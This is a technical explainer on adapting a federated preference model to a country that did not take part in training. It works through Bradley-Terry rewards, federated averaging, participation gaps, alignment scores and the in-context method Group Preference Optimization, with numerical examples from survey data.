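# Adapting a federated preference model to a user group that did not take part in training

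## Federated preference models and the group that arrives late

A preference predictor is a model that estimates how much a person or group would favour a given answer to a question. Developers of language models train such predictors on recorded human choices. The language model then writes answers, the predictor scores them, and an optimisation procedure shifts the language model towards answers that score well. A predictor used this way is called a reward model, and the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). But records of people's preferences can reveal their politics, culture and private tastes, and privacy law often stops the holders of such records from pooling them. Federated learning lets the holders train a shared model without pooling their records. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the model's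 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to a central server, which merges them into one model.

Suppose that survey institutes in the United States, Turkey and Germany have trained a shared predictor of public opinion in this way. A Russian institute now wants to use it for Russians, who are an unseen group because none of their data entered the training. The consortium is invented, but opinions in these countries do differ. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, compiled 2,556 multiple-choice questions from two cross-national surveys, together with each country's answers. One question asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The economy was chosen by 41.2% of respondents in the United States, 48.67% in Turkey and 83.08% in Russia. A predictor that averaged the American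 and Turkish figures would estimate about 45%, which is 38 percentage points below the Russian figure.

In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) let each group score a language model's answers with a frozen preference predictor, and they treated the predictor's output as a stand-in for the group's true opinions. If that output is wrong about Russians, the optimisation pushes the language model towards the wrong target.

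### Two forms of preference data

For each country and survey question, the data give the share of respondents to that question who chose each answer option. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) gives the example of a question on Germany's influence in the EU, with the options "too much", "too little", "about the right amount" and "don't know/refused". A country's record for that question is four numbers that sum to one. Each country is one federated client and holds such a record for every question it answered. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) trains on such records by pairing the question with each option. Each pair is one training example, and the option's share is the number to predict.

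This format records how much people within a country disagree, but not who holds which view. Durmus and colleagues concede that a country's average hides large differences of opinion among its people, and a predictor fitted to "Russia" has the same limitation.

The other format is a choice between two responses. An annotator reads a prompt and two candidate answers, A and B, and picks one. A single label of this kind carries no percentages, so a model has to infer from many of them how strongly people favour one answer over another. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every response a numerical reward r and sets

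P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the gap is 1 and the model predicts that people will pick A about 73% of the time. Raising both rewards by ten does not change the prediction, because only the gap enters the formula. Training adjusts the rewards to reduce the loss, which for each pair is −log of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. With a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B.

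Treating everyone who did not choose the economy as having chosen democracy gives a rough conversion between the two formats. The American share of 41.2% then corresponds to a Bradley-Terry reward gap (economy minus democracy) of −0.36, which slightly favours democracy. The Russian share corresponds to a gap of +1.59, which favours the economy. Because the signs differ, no single reward gap can be right for both countries.

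The model's central assumption is that a single reward function lies behind everybody's choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists differences between annotators among the ways real preferences violate this assumption. It also cites a result that, when annotators differ, no finite dataset consisting only of pairwise choices is enough to recover the mix of preferences in the population. Federated data are better suited to this problem than anonymous labels. The method in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) requires only several choices known to come from the same annotator, and a client that holds its own records meets that condition by construction.

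### One round of federated averaging

The standard way to merge the clients' models is federated averaging (FedAvg), which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced for mobile phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Training proceeds in communication rounds, each of which runs as follows.

1. The server selects the clients for the round (a random fraction of them where there are many) and sends each one the current parameters.
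2. Each selected client trains its copy on its own data for a fixed number of passes, by gradient descent: many small changes to the parameters, each of which lowers the loss a little.
3. Each client sends the changed parameters back. The data stay where they are.
4. The server takes a weighted average of what it has received, and the average is the starting point of the next round.

The new shared parameters are θ = Σ p_g θ_g, where θ_g are the parameters that group g returned and p_g is that group's share of all training examples. If the American institute holds 1,200 examples, the Turkish one 600 and the German one 200, the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a parameter is 0.9 after local training in the United States, 0.1 in Turkey and −0.4 in Germany, the server computes 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−0.4) = 0.53. Equal weights would give 0.20. The weighted result is closer to the American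 value because that institute has the most examples, while the German value, which has the opposite sign, lowers the sum by only 0.04.

The weights are based on the number of examples, not people, so a country that took part in more surveys would have more influence on the model than a populous one that took part in few. A country that joins after the last training round has a weight of zero.

The Russian institute also cannot train its own predictor from scratch and ask the server to average it in. Averaging works because all clients start each round from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on a different set of 600 images. The average of the two networks was better than either when they had started from the same values, but much worse than either when they had started from different random values. An outsider's independently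 trained model also starts from different values than the clients' models, so averaging it in should work badly too.

Federated averaging does not fully protect privacy. McMahan and colleagues point out that an update can reveal the data it was computed from. In a simple text model whose inputs are word counts, for example, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words a user typed. One advantage of letting a new group adapt a finished model on its own machines is that the group does not have to send any updates.

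### When clients contradict each other

Researchers in federated learning have long dealt with clients whose data differ. One person photographs dogs and another photographs food, but both would give the same picture the same label, so a model with enough capacity can serve them both. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, distinguish this from preference heterogeneity, in which clients give opposite labels to the same pair of answers. Poddar and colleagues give the example of users who prefer detailed replies and users who prefer short ones, who would choose differently between the same two replies without either being wrong.

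If two clients with equally many examples label a pair of responses in opposite ways, the reward gap that minimises their joint Bradley-Terry loss is zero. The model then predicts 50% for each response and has learned nothing that helps either client. If one client has three times as much data, the best gap is 1.10 and the model predicts 75% for the majority's choice. Compared with a 50% prediction, the majority's loss on the pair falls from 0.69 to 0.29, while the minority's doubles to 1.39. More data in the same proportions will not help, because it does not change the optimum.

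A model fitted to pooled preferences can also favour a compromise that no group strongly prefers. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of several such models. They give an example with three equally common types of reader. One strongly favours long summaries, one strongly favours short ones, and one mildly prefers medium length. With the rewards assigned in the example, medium length wins 50.3% of pooled comparisons against each of the other lengths, so a reward fitted to the pooled choices ranks it first, even though it has the lowest average reward across the three types.

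Kim and colleagues tested a shared reward model in a federated simulation with 40 clients in four groups. The groups had opposing preferences about language level (elementary or PhD) and humour (present or absent). With ten clients in each group, the model picked the right response in 50.4% of cases, no better than guessing, and accuracy ranged from roughly 20% in one group to 80% in another. When two groups had fifteen clients each and the other two only five, average accuracy rose to 61.8%, but the gap between groups widened, with 98% for one of the large groups and about 10% for one of the small ones. All of these clients had helped to train the model. The simulated conflict is also sharper than it would be among people, because every client in a group follows the group's rule. On a dataset of summaries judged by 34 human annotators, the shared model reached 60.8% accuracy before any adaptation.

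A server that averages rewards instead of parameters also favours the majority. In their *APPA* experiments, Srewa and colleagues gave more weight to groups that the language model had so far served badly, which improved the result for the worst-off group by up to 28% over a plain average. This reweighting doesn't help a late group, because the server can only apply it to groups taking part in training.

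The shared model can still be useful to a newcomer. Kim and colleagues suggest that preference learning involves detecting what distinguishes two responses and deciding which side of that difference is better. Clients that disagree completely about humour still need a model that can recognise it. If Kim and colleagues are right, the Russian institute can rely on the shared predictor for detection and has to supply only the decision. The predictor also needs some information about Russians, because its output can't change unless its parameters or input do.

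### What the newcomer may do

Here, "without retraining from scratch" means without starting a new federated run. In Kim and colleagues' main experiments, such a run took 400 communication rounds, with five clients per round and 30 training steps per client, or 60,000 local steps in total. The American, Turkish and German institutes will not want to repeat that every time a country joins, and they may no longer have the data. The remaining options are to freeze the predictor's weights and change its inputs, or to update the weights briefly on the newcomer's data alone, with no further communication. Kim and colleagues tested updates of 10 to 240 steps.

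Within those limits there are four routes.

- Context examples: the Russian institute gives the frozen predictor some questions along with the Russian answers to them, and the predictor estimates the answers to other questions, a method that Zhao and colleagues developed on pooled data and Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *PluralLLM*, carried over to federated averaging.
- A latent preference vector: an additional network, the encoder, condenses the newcomer's choices into a short list of numbers that the reward model takes as an extra input, as Poddar and colleagues proposed for pooled data and Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, for federated clients.
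- Matching to known groups: the server keeps several models or profiles from the training period, each for a cluster of similar clients, and the newcomer adopts whichever fits its own data best, for instance the model with the lowest loss on a few examples set aside for the purpose.
- Local fine-tuning: the newcomer continues the gradient training of the shared model on its own data and keeps the result for itself.

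The baseline for all four is the unadapted shared model, as the server left it after the last round. It requires no labels or computation from the new group, and it may already be good enough for a country whose opinions are close to those of the largest training group. Adaptation can make a predictor less accurate, because with few examples it may fit chance patterns in them.

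## What counts as an unseen group and how adaptation is scored

Researchers use the word "unseen" for tests of very different difficulty. In the easiest test, only the question is new. The American institute, for example, took part in training, and the predictor has to estimate American answers to a question that was not in the training data. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained language models on the answers of 22 groups in the United States. They then tested the models on the same groups with questions from other waves of the same survey and, separately, with questions from a different institution's survey.

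A new client of a familiar type is somewhat harder. If a client added to Kim and colleagues' simulation followed one of the four groups' rules, it would bring new data but no new preferences, so the predictor would only have to identify which rule applies. Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on real individuals. They drew 100 participants from each of 15 surveys, trained on 40% of these people and tested on the other 60%.

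A new group can also consist largely of people whose answers are already in the training data under other labels. Adaptation is hardest when the new group has preferences that no training group shares, because the model can learn them only from that group's own data.

### Groups that share members

Many experiments on US groups use OpinionQA, a dataset that Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built from Pew Research Center polls for *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They computed each group's answer distribution by adding up the answers of all respondents with a given trait, so a Protestant Republican man's answer counts towards "Protestant", "Republican" and "male".

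Suppose an experimenter holds out "Republican" and trains on the other groups. In one wave of the survey, according to Suh and colleagues, 44.3% of respondents were male, 54.6% were female and 29.1% were Republican. Even if the 1.1% in neither gender group were all Republicans, at least 96% of Republicans would still be in the "male" or "female" data. Holding out the label therefore removes the Republican totals from training but keeps nearly all of the Republicans' answers, combined with those of other respondents.

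Holding out "male" is an even weaker test, because the training data almost determine men's answers. Four ethnic groups cover about 96% of the sample, so their combined answers come close to the national figure. If 50% of all respondents choose an option, 40% of women choose it, and women are 55% of the sample, then 62% of men must have chosen it. A model that has fitted the other groups well already contains most of the information needed to predict men's answers, even though it isn't programmed to do this subtraction.

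Suh and colleagues' test on age groups is harder to classify because it combines new questions with a new way of grouping people whose opinions were already in the training data. They trained on no age group, then tested on people aged 18 to 29, among others. Almost all people of that age are men or women, so their opinions did shape the training data. But the test questions came from survey waves outside the training set, so the age group's answers could not be found by simple subtraction.

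Countries are a cleaner choice because their samples do not share respondents. Zhao and colleagues used 14 countries, including Australia and New Zealand. If only one of these two is in the training set, opinions in the other may still be similar to those the model was trained on.

Whether a group's preferences are new also depends on the question. On the choice between democracy and the economy, Russians are far outside the range between Americans and Turks. But about 31% of both Americans and Russians say sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, according to Durmus and colleagues. A predictor trained on Americans could get the second question right for Russians without adaptation, and an average over many such questions would hide its failure on the first.

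An unseen group can also combine familiar preferences in a new way. Suppose some training clients want short, funny answers, others want short, serious ones, and the rest want long, serious ones. A new client who wants long, funny answers shares each preference with some training clients, but no training client has both. A model that has learned length and humour as separate dimensions may still predict this client's preferences well, whereas a model that has only learned the three client types has none that matches.

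A study can report how far each held-out group's answers are from those of the nearest training group. Without that figure, a reader cannot tell whether "generalises to unseen groups" means adapting from Australians to New Zealanders or from Americans to Russians.

### The participation gap

Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, separate two reasons why a federated model does worse in use than in training. It meets new data, and it meets new clients. They define two differences in average loss:

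out-of-sample gap = loss on new data from participating clients − loss on their training data

participation gap = loss on data from non-participating clients − loss on new data from participating clients

Measuring both gaps requires a three-way split. The experimenter first sets aside some entire clients, for example 20%, and then some of the data from each remaining client. Both steps are needed because holding out only data leaves no new clients to test, and if only clients are held out, the two gaps can't be separated. According to *Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025), most existing studies focus on the out-of-sample gap.

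Yuan and colleagues measured both gaps on four image tasks and two text tasks. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, the federated model correctly classified 99.8% of its training images, 57.2% of new images from participating clients and 54.2% of images from other clients. The out-of-sample gap in accuracy is 42.6 points and the participation gap is 3.0. On handwritten digits, the three figures were 100%, 99.6% and 98.9%. The participation gap was only 0.7 points, but the error rate nearly tripled, from 0.4% to 1.1%, for writers who had not taken part in training. Non-participating clients also tended to have a longer tail of poor results, so Yuan and colleagues recommend reporting the spread across clients as well as the average.

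These numbers don't reliably indicate how large the gap is for preferences, because clients seldom disagree about what an image shows. If every training group prefers short answers, a predictor can be right about all of them on new questions but wrong almost every time about a newcomer who prefers long answers. Its out-of-sample gap would be close to zero and its participation gap close to the maximum.

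Simulated clients can hide the participation gap. Yuan and colleagues divided the same handwritten digits among clients in two ways. Dividing them by writer produced a clear gap. Drawing all the images from a common pool and giving each client its own mix of digits produced almost none, even though the clients' label mixes differed more. A new client might have more sixes than others, but its sixes looked like theirs. Simulated preference data carry the same risk. If the experimenter generates both training and test clients from the same few rules, a small gap is weak evidence that the gap would be small for real groups.

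The participation gap can also be measured after adaptation. Yuan and colleagues suggest letting both participating and non-participating clients fine-tune the shared model and comparing the results. Suppose the shared model is 70% accurate for participants and 50% for newcomers, and fine-tuning raises these figures to 80% and 77%. The gap has fallen from 20 points to 3, so the newcomers have lost little by missing the training. If the gap stays large, it measures what they would have gained by joining, and a consortium could use it to persuade other institutes to take part.

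### Why the number of groups matters

Behind these definitions is an assumption that there is a population of possible clients, and that the training clients and the newcomers are both random draws from it. Each client c has its own data distribution D_c, and the population is a distribution P over clients. The aim of training, leaving out any weighting of clients, is to minimise

F(θ) = E_{c∼P} E_{ξ∼D_c} [ loss(θ, ξ) ],

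which means: draw a client, draw an example ξ from that client's data, compute the loss, and average over many such draws. More answers from the same client improve the estimate of the inner average, but only more clients improve the estimate of the outer one.

Suppose the share of people who put the economy first varies between countries with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and a consortium wants to estimate the average over all countries. With three countries and 1,000 respondents in each, the standard error is about 11.6 points. Surveying ten times as many people in each country reduces it only to 11.5, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from which three countries took part. Adding three more countries with 1,000 respondents each reduces it to 8.2.

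To adapt, the predictor has to learn how answers to two questions vary together across groups, not just their average, so that it can infer Russian answers to one question from Russian answers to the other. With three training countries, it has three cases to learn from for any pair of questions, however many people each institute interviewed. Additional questions help to the extent that the same pattern recurs in them, but they do not add countries in which the pattern might not hold.

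Yuan and colleagues tested the trade-off on handwritten digits by fixing the total amount of training data and varying how many clients supplied it, from 5% of the clients with 128 examples each to 80% with 8 each. The model did better as more clients contributed, both on new data from participants and on data from clients who had not taken part.

Survey experiments have few groups by this standard. With 60% of 14 countries used for training, the model learns from about eight, and these aren't a random sample, because Zhao and colleagues chose the 14 from 138 to cover several continents. Splitting the 14 at random into training and test countries makes the two sets alike on average, so the experiment satisfies the assumption by construction. A real consortium may not satisfy it, because the institutes that join first may be those with money, technical staff and compatible privacy laws, and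 the countries that join later may also differ from them in opinion. If they do, a random split of the early members overestimates how well the model will do for latecomers.

### Alignment scores

For survey data, researchers compare the predicted distribution of answers with the actual one. The alignment score is one minus the distance between the two distributions, averaged over questions. The distance measure depends on whether the answer options are ordered.

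For ordered options, such as "a great deal" to "not at all", Santurkar and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance. It measures how much probability has to move, multiplied by how many steps it has to move, to turn one distribution into the other. With options numbered 1 to N, it is easiest to compute from cumulative shares. Let F(i) be the total share of options 1 to i in the true answers and G(i) the same total in the prediction. Then

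W = Σ |F(i) − G(i)|, and the score for the question is 1 − W / (N − 1).

Dividing by N − 1, the largest possible distance, keeps the score between 0 and 1.

Suppose the true answers are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the prediction is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The cumulative shares are (0.5, 0.8, 1) and (0.4, 0.8, 1). They differ by 0.1 at the first option and agree elsewhere, so W = 0.1 and the score is 1 − 0.1/2 = 0.95. A uniform guess gives each option a third, with cumulative shares of (0.33, 0.67, 1). The differences are 0.17 and 0.13, so W = 0.30 and the score is 0.85. The prediction therefore scores only 0.10 higher than a guess that uses no information about anyone's preferences.

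For options without an order, Zhao and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon distance, following Durmus and colleagues. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) gives the formula. Let p be the true distribution, q the prediction and m their midpoint, (p + q)/2. Then

JS distance = √( ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m) ), where KL(p‖m) = Σ p_i log(p_i / m_i).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how poorly one distribution approximates another. With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon (JS) distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no options in common.

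The Wasserstein and Jensen-Shannon distances can give very different results. Santurkar and colleagues imagine a question to which everybody answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. One model puts all its probability on the neighbouring option, "a fair amount", and another puts it all on "not at all". The Wasserstein score is 0.67 for the first model and 0 for the second, whereas the Jensen-Shannon score is 0 for both. However, taking order into account helps only when the options are ordered. Options such as "don't know" have no natural place on a scale, and Santurkar and colleagues leave refusals out of the distance. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both distances and their average to check whether the results depend on the choice.

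The square root also causes confusion. Without it, the quantity is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is much smaller when the distributions are close together. The table shows the same two predictions scored in all three ways.

| Prediction for (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Wasserstein score | 1 − JS distance | 1 − JS divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Uniform guess | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

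*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) uses the divergence, and Durmus and colleagues use the distance. In *PluralLLM*, Srewa and colleagues name the distance in the text but describe the divergence in a footnote. Their printed formula also lacks the "one minus", although they treat higher scores as better. A reader therefore needs to check the formulas before comparing an alignment score of 0.9 in one paper with 0.9 in another.

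A perfect score is also out of reach, because the answers used for scoring come from a sample of people. Suh and colleagues estimated this limit by repeatedly resampling the original respondents and comparing the resulting answer distributions with the original ones. The average Wasserstein distance on OpinionQA was 0.031, against 0.178 for a uniform guess, so a predictor with an average distance of 0.10 has closed 53% of the gap between the uniform guess and the limit. The limit is higher for groups with few respondents: 0.043 for people who did not finish high school, compared with 0.014 for those aged 30 to 49.

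### Accuracy and win rates

When annotators choose between two responses, the usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the predictor gives the higher reward to the response the annotator chose. Random guessing gives 50%. The measure ignores the predictor's confidence, so a correct prediction with a probability of 51% counts as much as one with 99%.

The highest accuracy a predictor can reach on individual choices depends on how much the group's members agree. If 60% of a group prefer answer A to answer B, the best a predictor can do is pick A every time, which matches 60% of individual choices. The same accuracy would be poor for a group whose members mostly agree. Some studies avoid this problem by testing against the group's majority choice, but that score doesn't measure how well the predictor estimates the size of the minority.

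For multiple-choice questions, the corresponding measure is how often the option with the highest predicted share is the most popular one. Zhao and colleagues use a version of it for individuals, who each choose one option. For groups it can be misleading, because a method can pick the most popular option more often and still misjudge how people divided. Suh and colleagues tested Modular Pluralism, which combines the outputs of several language models, each fine-tuned on a different community's texts. It reduced the error rate for the top choice on OpinionQA from 72.7% to 55.6%, but its average Wasserstein distance was 0.285, much worse than the 0.178 of a uniform guess.

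Win rate measures a later stage, after the experimenter has used the predictor to adapt a language model. The adapted and unadapted versions answer the same prompts, and another language model judges which answer suits the group better. If the judge picks the adapted version's answer for 65 of 100 prompts, the win rate is 65%. Since a judge may favour whichever answer comes first, a careful experimenter presents each pair in both orders.

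The reliability of the result depends on how accurately the judge represents the group. Durmus and colleagues asked a language model how someone from Russia would answer a question about sex between unmarried adults. It gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9%, more than double the share of Russians who actually chose that answer. Later models may do better than this one from 2023, but a judge with the same bias would favor answers that match the stereotype. The experimenter should check the judge against choices that members of the new group actually made before relying on a win rate.

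Zhao and colleagues also use "win rate" in another sense. They propose sampling several answers from a language model, using the preference predictor to compare every pair, and keeping the answer that wins most often. This win rate cannot show that the predictor is right about the group, because it is calculated from the predictor's own comparisons.

### Comparing groups with each other

An average over groups can hide one that the model serves badly. In *PluralLLM*, Srewa and colleagues measure the differences with a Fairness Index. If μ is the mean of the groups' alignment scores and σ their standard deviation, then

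CoV = σ/μ and Fairness Index = 1 / (1 + CoV²).

CoV is the coefficient of variation. The index is 1 when all groups have the same score and falls very slowly as the scores spread out. For example, two groups at 0.8 and 0.6 have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the CoV is 0.14, its square is 0.02, and the index is 0.98. Yet the gap of 0.2 between these groups is twice the difference between the good prediction and the uniform guess in the Wasserstein example. Nine groups at 0.8 and a tenth at 0.4 also give an index of about 0.98.

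The index squares the variation in alignment scores relative to their mean. This variation is rarely large, because even an uninformed guess scores well, and squaring makes it smaller. The index also doesn't depend on whether the scores are good, so two groups that both score 0.3 have an index of exactly 1. In their study of preference aggregation, Srewa and colleagues applied a fairness index to the rewards that different groups gave the same answer, and even a baseline they describe as suboptimal reached values between 0.83 and 0.98.

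The lowest score of any group is more informative, and Srewa and colleagues report it in that study and in *APPA*. But in *APPA* they take the minimum over the training groups, and a group that joins later may score far lower than any of them. To measure how well a model serves latecomers, a study has to report the minimum over held-out groups, preferably alongside each group's own score.

### What to compare the adapted model with

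Uninformed predictions can score well, so an alignment score for an unseen group means little by itself. A convincing test includes at least four comparisons, all on questions that are not among the new group's examples.

- **A uniform guess** shows how much of the score requires no knowledge of anyone's opinions.
- **The average of the training groups' answers** to the same question shows how far general public opinion gets. Santurkar and colleagues found that each of 60 US groups was closer to the whole population than any of the nine language models they tested, so this is a demanding baseline.
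- **The same model without the new group's examples** shows what adaptation adds to the shared model.
- **The same model given another group's examples** shows whether the improvement depends on whose examples they are.

Of the two simple baselines, a uniform guess sometimes scores higher than the average of the training groups. If the training groups are Americans and Turks, the average puts support for the economy among Russians at 45%, which scores 0.62 on a two-option question, while a uniform guess of 50% scores 0.67. A result like this is a sign that the new group is outside the range of the training groups. If the training groups never answered the test question, there is no average to compute, so the unadapted model must be the baseline instead.

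Swapping in another group's examples is a useful check because any group's examples may help a little, for instance by showing the predictor that answers are seldom spread evenly over the options. If Turkish examples improve predictions for Russians as much as Russian examples do, the model has learned about surveys in general but nothing specific to Russians. The experimenter can run the same check on the other adaptation methods by inserting another client's preference vector, assigning the newcomer to the wrong cluster, or fine-tuning on another group's data.

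Suh and colleagues made this kind of comparison using group labels instead of examples. They gave the model the name of one group and compared its prediction with the answers of another. Among people, disagreement grows with the difference in education. The fine-tuned model reproduced that pattern, even for education levels missing from its training data, while the original model did not. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* includes a similar control that replaces the country in the prompt with a random one. Replacing Australia with New Zealand should change little even in a model that adapts perfectly, so a test should include substitutes that disagree strongly with the target group.

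The number of test groups also limits what such comparisons can establish. Holding out 40% of 14 countries leaves five or six for testing. If the held-out countries stay the same, repeating the training with different random seeds shows how much the result varies between runs, but not how much it depends on which countries were held out.

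## Predicting a new group's preferences from a few examples

The Russian institute has a finished predictor and the results of a short survey. The easiest way to combine them is to put the survey results into the predictor's input as context examples and leave its weights unchanged. Zhao and colleagues designed Group Preference Optimization (GPO) for this purpose. They trained it centrally, with every group's records on one machine, so they tested context examples without the complications of federated training.

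GPO uses two networks. The first is an ordinary language model with frozen weights, which converts each pair of a question and an answer option into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The second is a small transformer, a network whose inputs, called tokens, exchange information through a mechanism called attention. Training teaches the transformer, which had six layers in these experiments, to read some embeddings together with a group's known shares and predict the same group's shares for other embeddings.

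### How the transformer reads a group's answers

Each answer option gives a pair (x, y), where x is the embedding and y is the share of the group that chose that option. The question on Germany's influence in the EU has four options, so it gives four pairs. The x values are the same for every country because the text is the same, but the y values differ.

Embeddings keep the input short. Fifteen survey questions with their options and percentages would make a long prompt if written out as text. GPO uses one token for each question-option pair, so 15 questions with four options each take up 60 tokens. Zhao and colleagues tried three ways of getting one embedding from a whole text. Averaging the language model's vectors over all the words gave an alignment score of 0.946 on US groups, using only the last word's vector gave 0.903, and joining the two vectors gave 0.942.

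Training repeats these steps:

1. Choose a training group g at random.
2. Choose a context size m at random.
3. Split the group's pairs at random into m context pairs and the remaining target pairs. All options of a question go to the same side.
4. Let the transformer predict y for each target from its x and the context pairs.
5. Adjust the transformer's weights so that the group's true shares become more probable.

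If the group has n pairs in total, training maximises

L(θ) = E_{g,m} [ Σ_{i=m+1}^{n} log p_θ( y_i | x_i, (x_1, y_1), …, (x_m, y_m) ) ].

The sum runs over the targets, and the expectation averages over groups and context sizes. Because the split is random, any question can serve as context in one step and as a target in the next. A new group can therefore supply whatever survey results it has. Varying m between 10 and 100 prepares the transformer for both short and long contexts. Each question's options stay together in the split because their shares add up to one, so a context with three of the four shares would reveal the fourth.

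GPO's transformer also differs from those in ordinary language models in that it doesn't add position encodings to its tokens. Word order matters in a sentence, but the order in which an institute lists its survey results carries no information about Russians. Without position encodings, shuffling the context examples has no effect on the prediction.

GPO joins each answer x and its share y into a single token because, without positional encodings, the transformer could not tell which share belongs to which answer if they were separate tokens. A target token has a zero in place of the share.

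An attention mask determines which tokens can attend to which others. Context tokens attend to each other, and target tokens attend only to the context. The estimate for one question is therefore the same whether the institute asks about that question alone or about 500 at once. This also means the transformer can't use relations between targets, but Zhao and colleagues tried versions that could and saw no noticeable improvement.

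GPO scored between 0.018 and 0.038 higher than a standard transformer that had position encodings, processed its input from left to right and predicted the targets one after another. Because the two designs differ in several respects, the comparison doesn't show which difference matters most.

### Adapting to a new country

Suppose the Russian institute has results for 15 survey questions and wants an estimate for the question about democracy and the economy. It runs each of the 15 questions, paired with each option, through the same frozen language model that the developers used in training, and attaches to each embedding the share of Russian respondents who chose that option. Then it embeds the two options of the new question, attaches zeros in place of the unknown shares, and passes everything through the transformer once.

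The model outputs one raw number per option, say 1.2 for the economy and −0.4 for democracy. A softmax turns these into shares by exponentiating each number and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Here e^1.2 is 3.32 and e^(−0.4) is 0.67, so the predicted shares are 83% and 17%.

The predictor's weights have not changed, so the institute can replace the context next year when it has a new survey, and a Brazilian institute can use the same predictor with Brazilian answers. Neither institute has to choose a learning rate or decide when to stop training.

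### What the predictor learns from many groups

A transformer trained on one country could ignore the context and memorise that country's answers, but this works poorly when it is trained on several countries. Suppose about 80% of people favour the economy in half of the training countries, and about 40% do in the other half. Without context, the safest prediction is 60%, which is off by about 20 percentage points every time. If people in the first half also worry much more about unemployment, the transformer can use the unemployment answer in the context to tell whether to predict 80% or 40%, and training rewards it for doing so. Over many questions, it learns which answers tend to go together.

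Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Whom to Query for What*, give a statistical account of this kind of learning, which goes back to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. They assume that an unobserved state U lies behind all of a respondent's answers. Under certain conditions, the probability of a series of answers is

P(y_1, …, y_T) = ∫ Π_t P(y_t | U) μ(dU),

where μ describes how common each state is. The best prediction of the next answer averages over all states, giving most weight to those that fit the answers so far. A model that predicts the next answer well must therefore have inferred something about U, even if no part of it represents U explicitly.

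In GPO, U is whatever makes one group's opinions differ from another's, and the transformer can learn how common each state of U is only from its training groups. If Russians worry about unemployment but favour democracy, and no training country combines the two, the context will mislead the predictor. More examples of the same kind would make the error worse. The institute would need examples on which Russians differ from the countries they otherwise resemble, and a predictor trained on groups where that difference matters.

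### Results on groups held out from training

Zhao and colleagues tested GPO on 22 US groups and 14 countries, training on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and testing on the rest. Each new group supplied 15 context examples with Alpaca-7B and 20 with Llama2-13B-chat, both language models from 2023.

The methods they compared it with fall into three families.

- **Prompting.** The language model reads either a description of the group or some of its answer distributions, and then answers the new question. Descriptions helped a little on US groups, but example distributions made the predictions worse than no group information at all. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the prompt format was unlike the text the models were trained on.
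- **Fine-tuning per group.** Gradient training adapts the language model, through a LoRA adapter, to the new group's 15 or 20 examples. Training it to give answers in the right proportions worked better than prompting. Training it as a reward model worked less well, possibly because it overfitted the few examples.
- **In-context fine-tuning.** The language model itself practises on the training groups, predicting some of a group's answers from others written out in the prompt. This is GPO's approach without the separate transformer, and it took about 4.7 times as long to train.

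On US groups, GPO scored 7.1% higher than the second-best method, in-context fine-tuning. On countries, it scored 8.4% higher than the second-best method. Both figures are averages over the two language models and the three splits. The table gives alignment scores with Alpaca-7B.

| Share of groups used for training | US groups, GPO | US groups, GPO with group descriptions | Countries, GPO | Countries, standard transformer |
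|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.920 | 0.900 | 0.798 | 0.780 |
| 60% | 0.926 | 0.916 | 0.820 | 0.782 |
| 80% | 0.946 | 0.926 | 0.799 | 0.772 |

The caption of the comparison with the standard transformer names both datasets, but the scores are almost certainly for the countries, since the US scores for the same model and splits are more than 0.1 higher. That gap is weak evidence about which dataset is harder to predict, because the US scores use the Wasserstein distance and the country scores use the Jensen-Shannon distance.

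The US scores rise with the number of training groups, but the country scores do not. Either pattern could come from the choice of test groups. With 80% of the groups in training, only about four US groups or three countries remain for testing, so one unusual country can move the average a good deal. The rise in the US scores could also come from overlapping membership, since each added training group brings in more answers from people who are in the test groups too.

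Zhao and colleagues varied the number of context examples for Nigeria. GPO's score rose clearly with fewer than ten examples. The few-shot prompt levelled off and was less consistent between runs, while per-group fine-tuning improved slowly with more examples. This is the most encouraging result in the paper for an institute that can only run a short questionnaire, but it covers one country with three random seeds.

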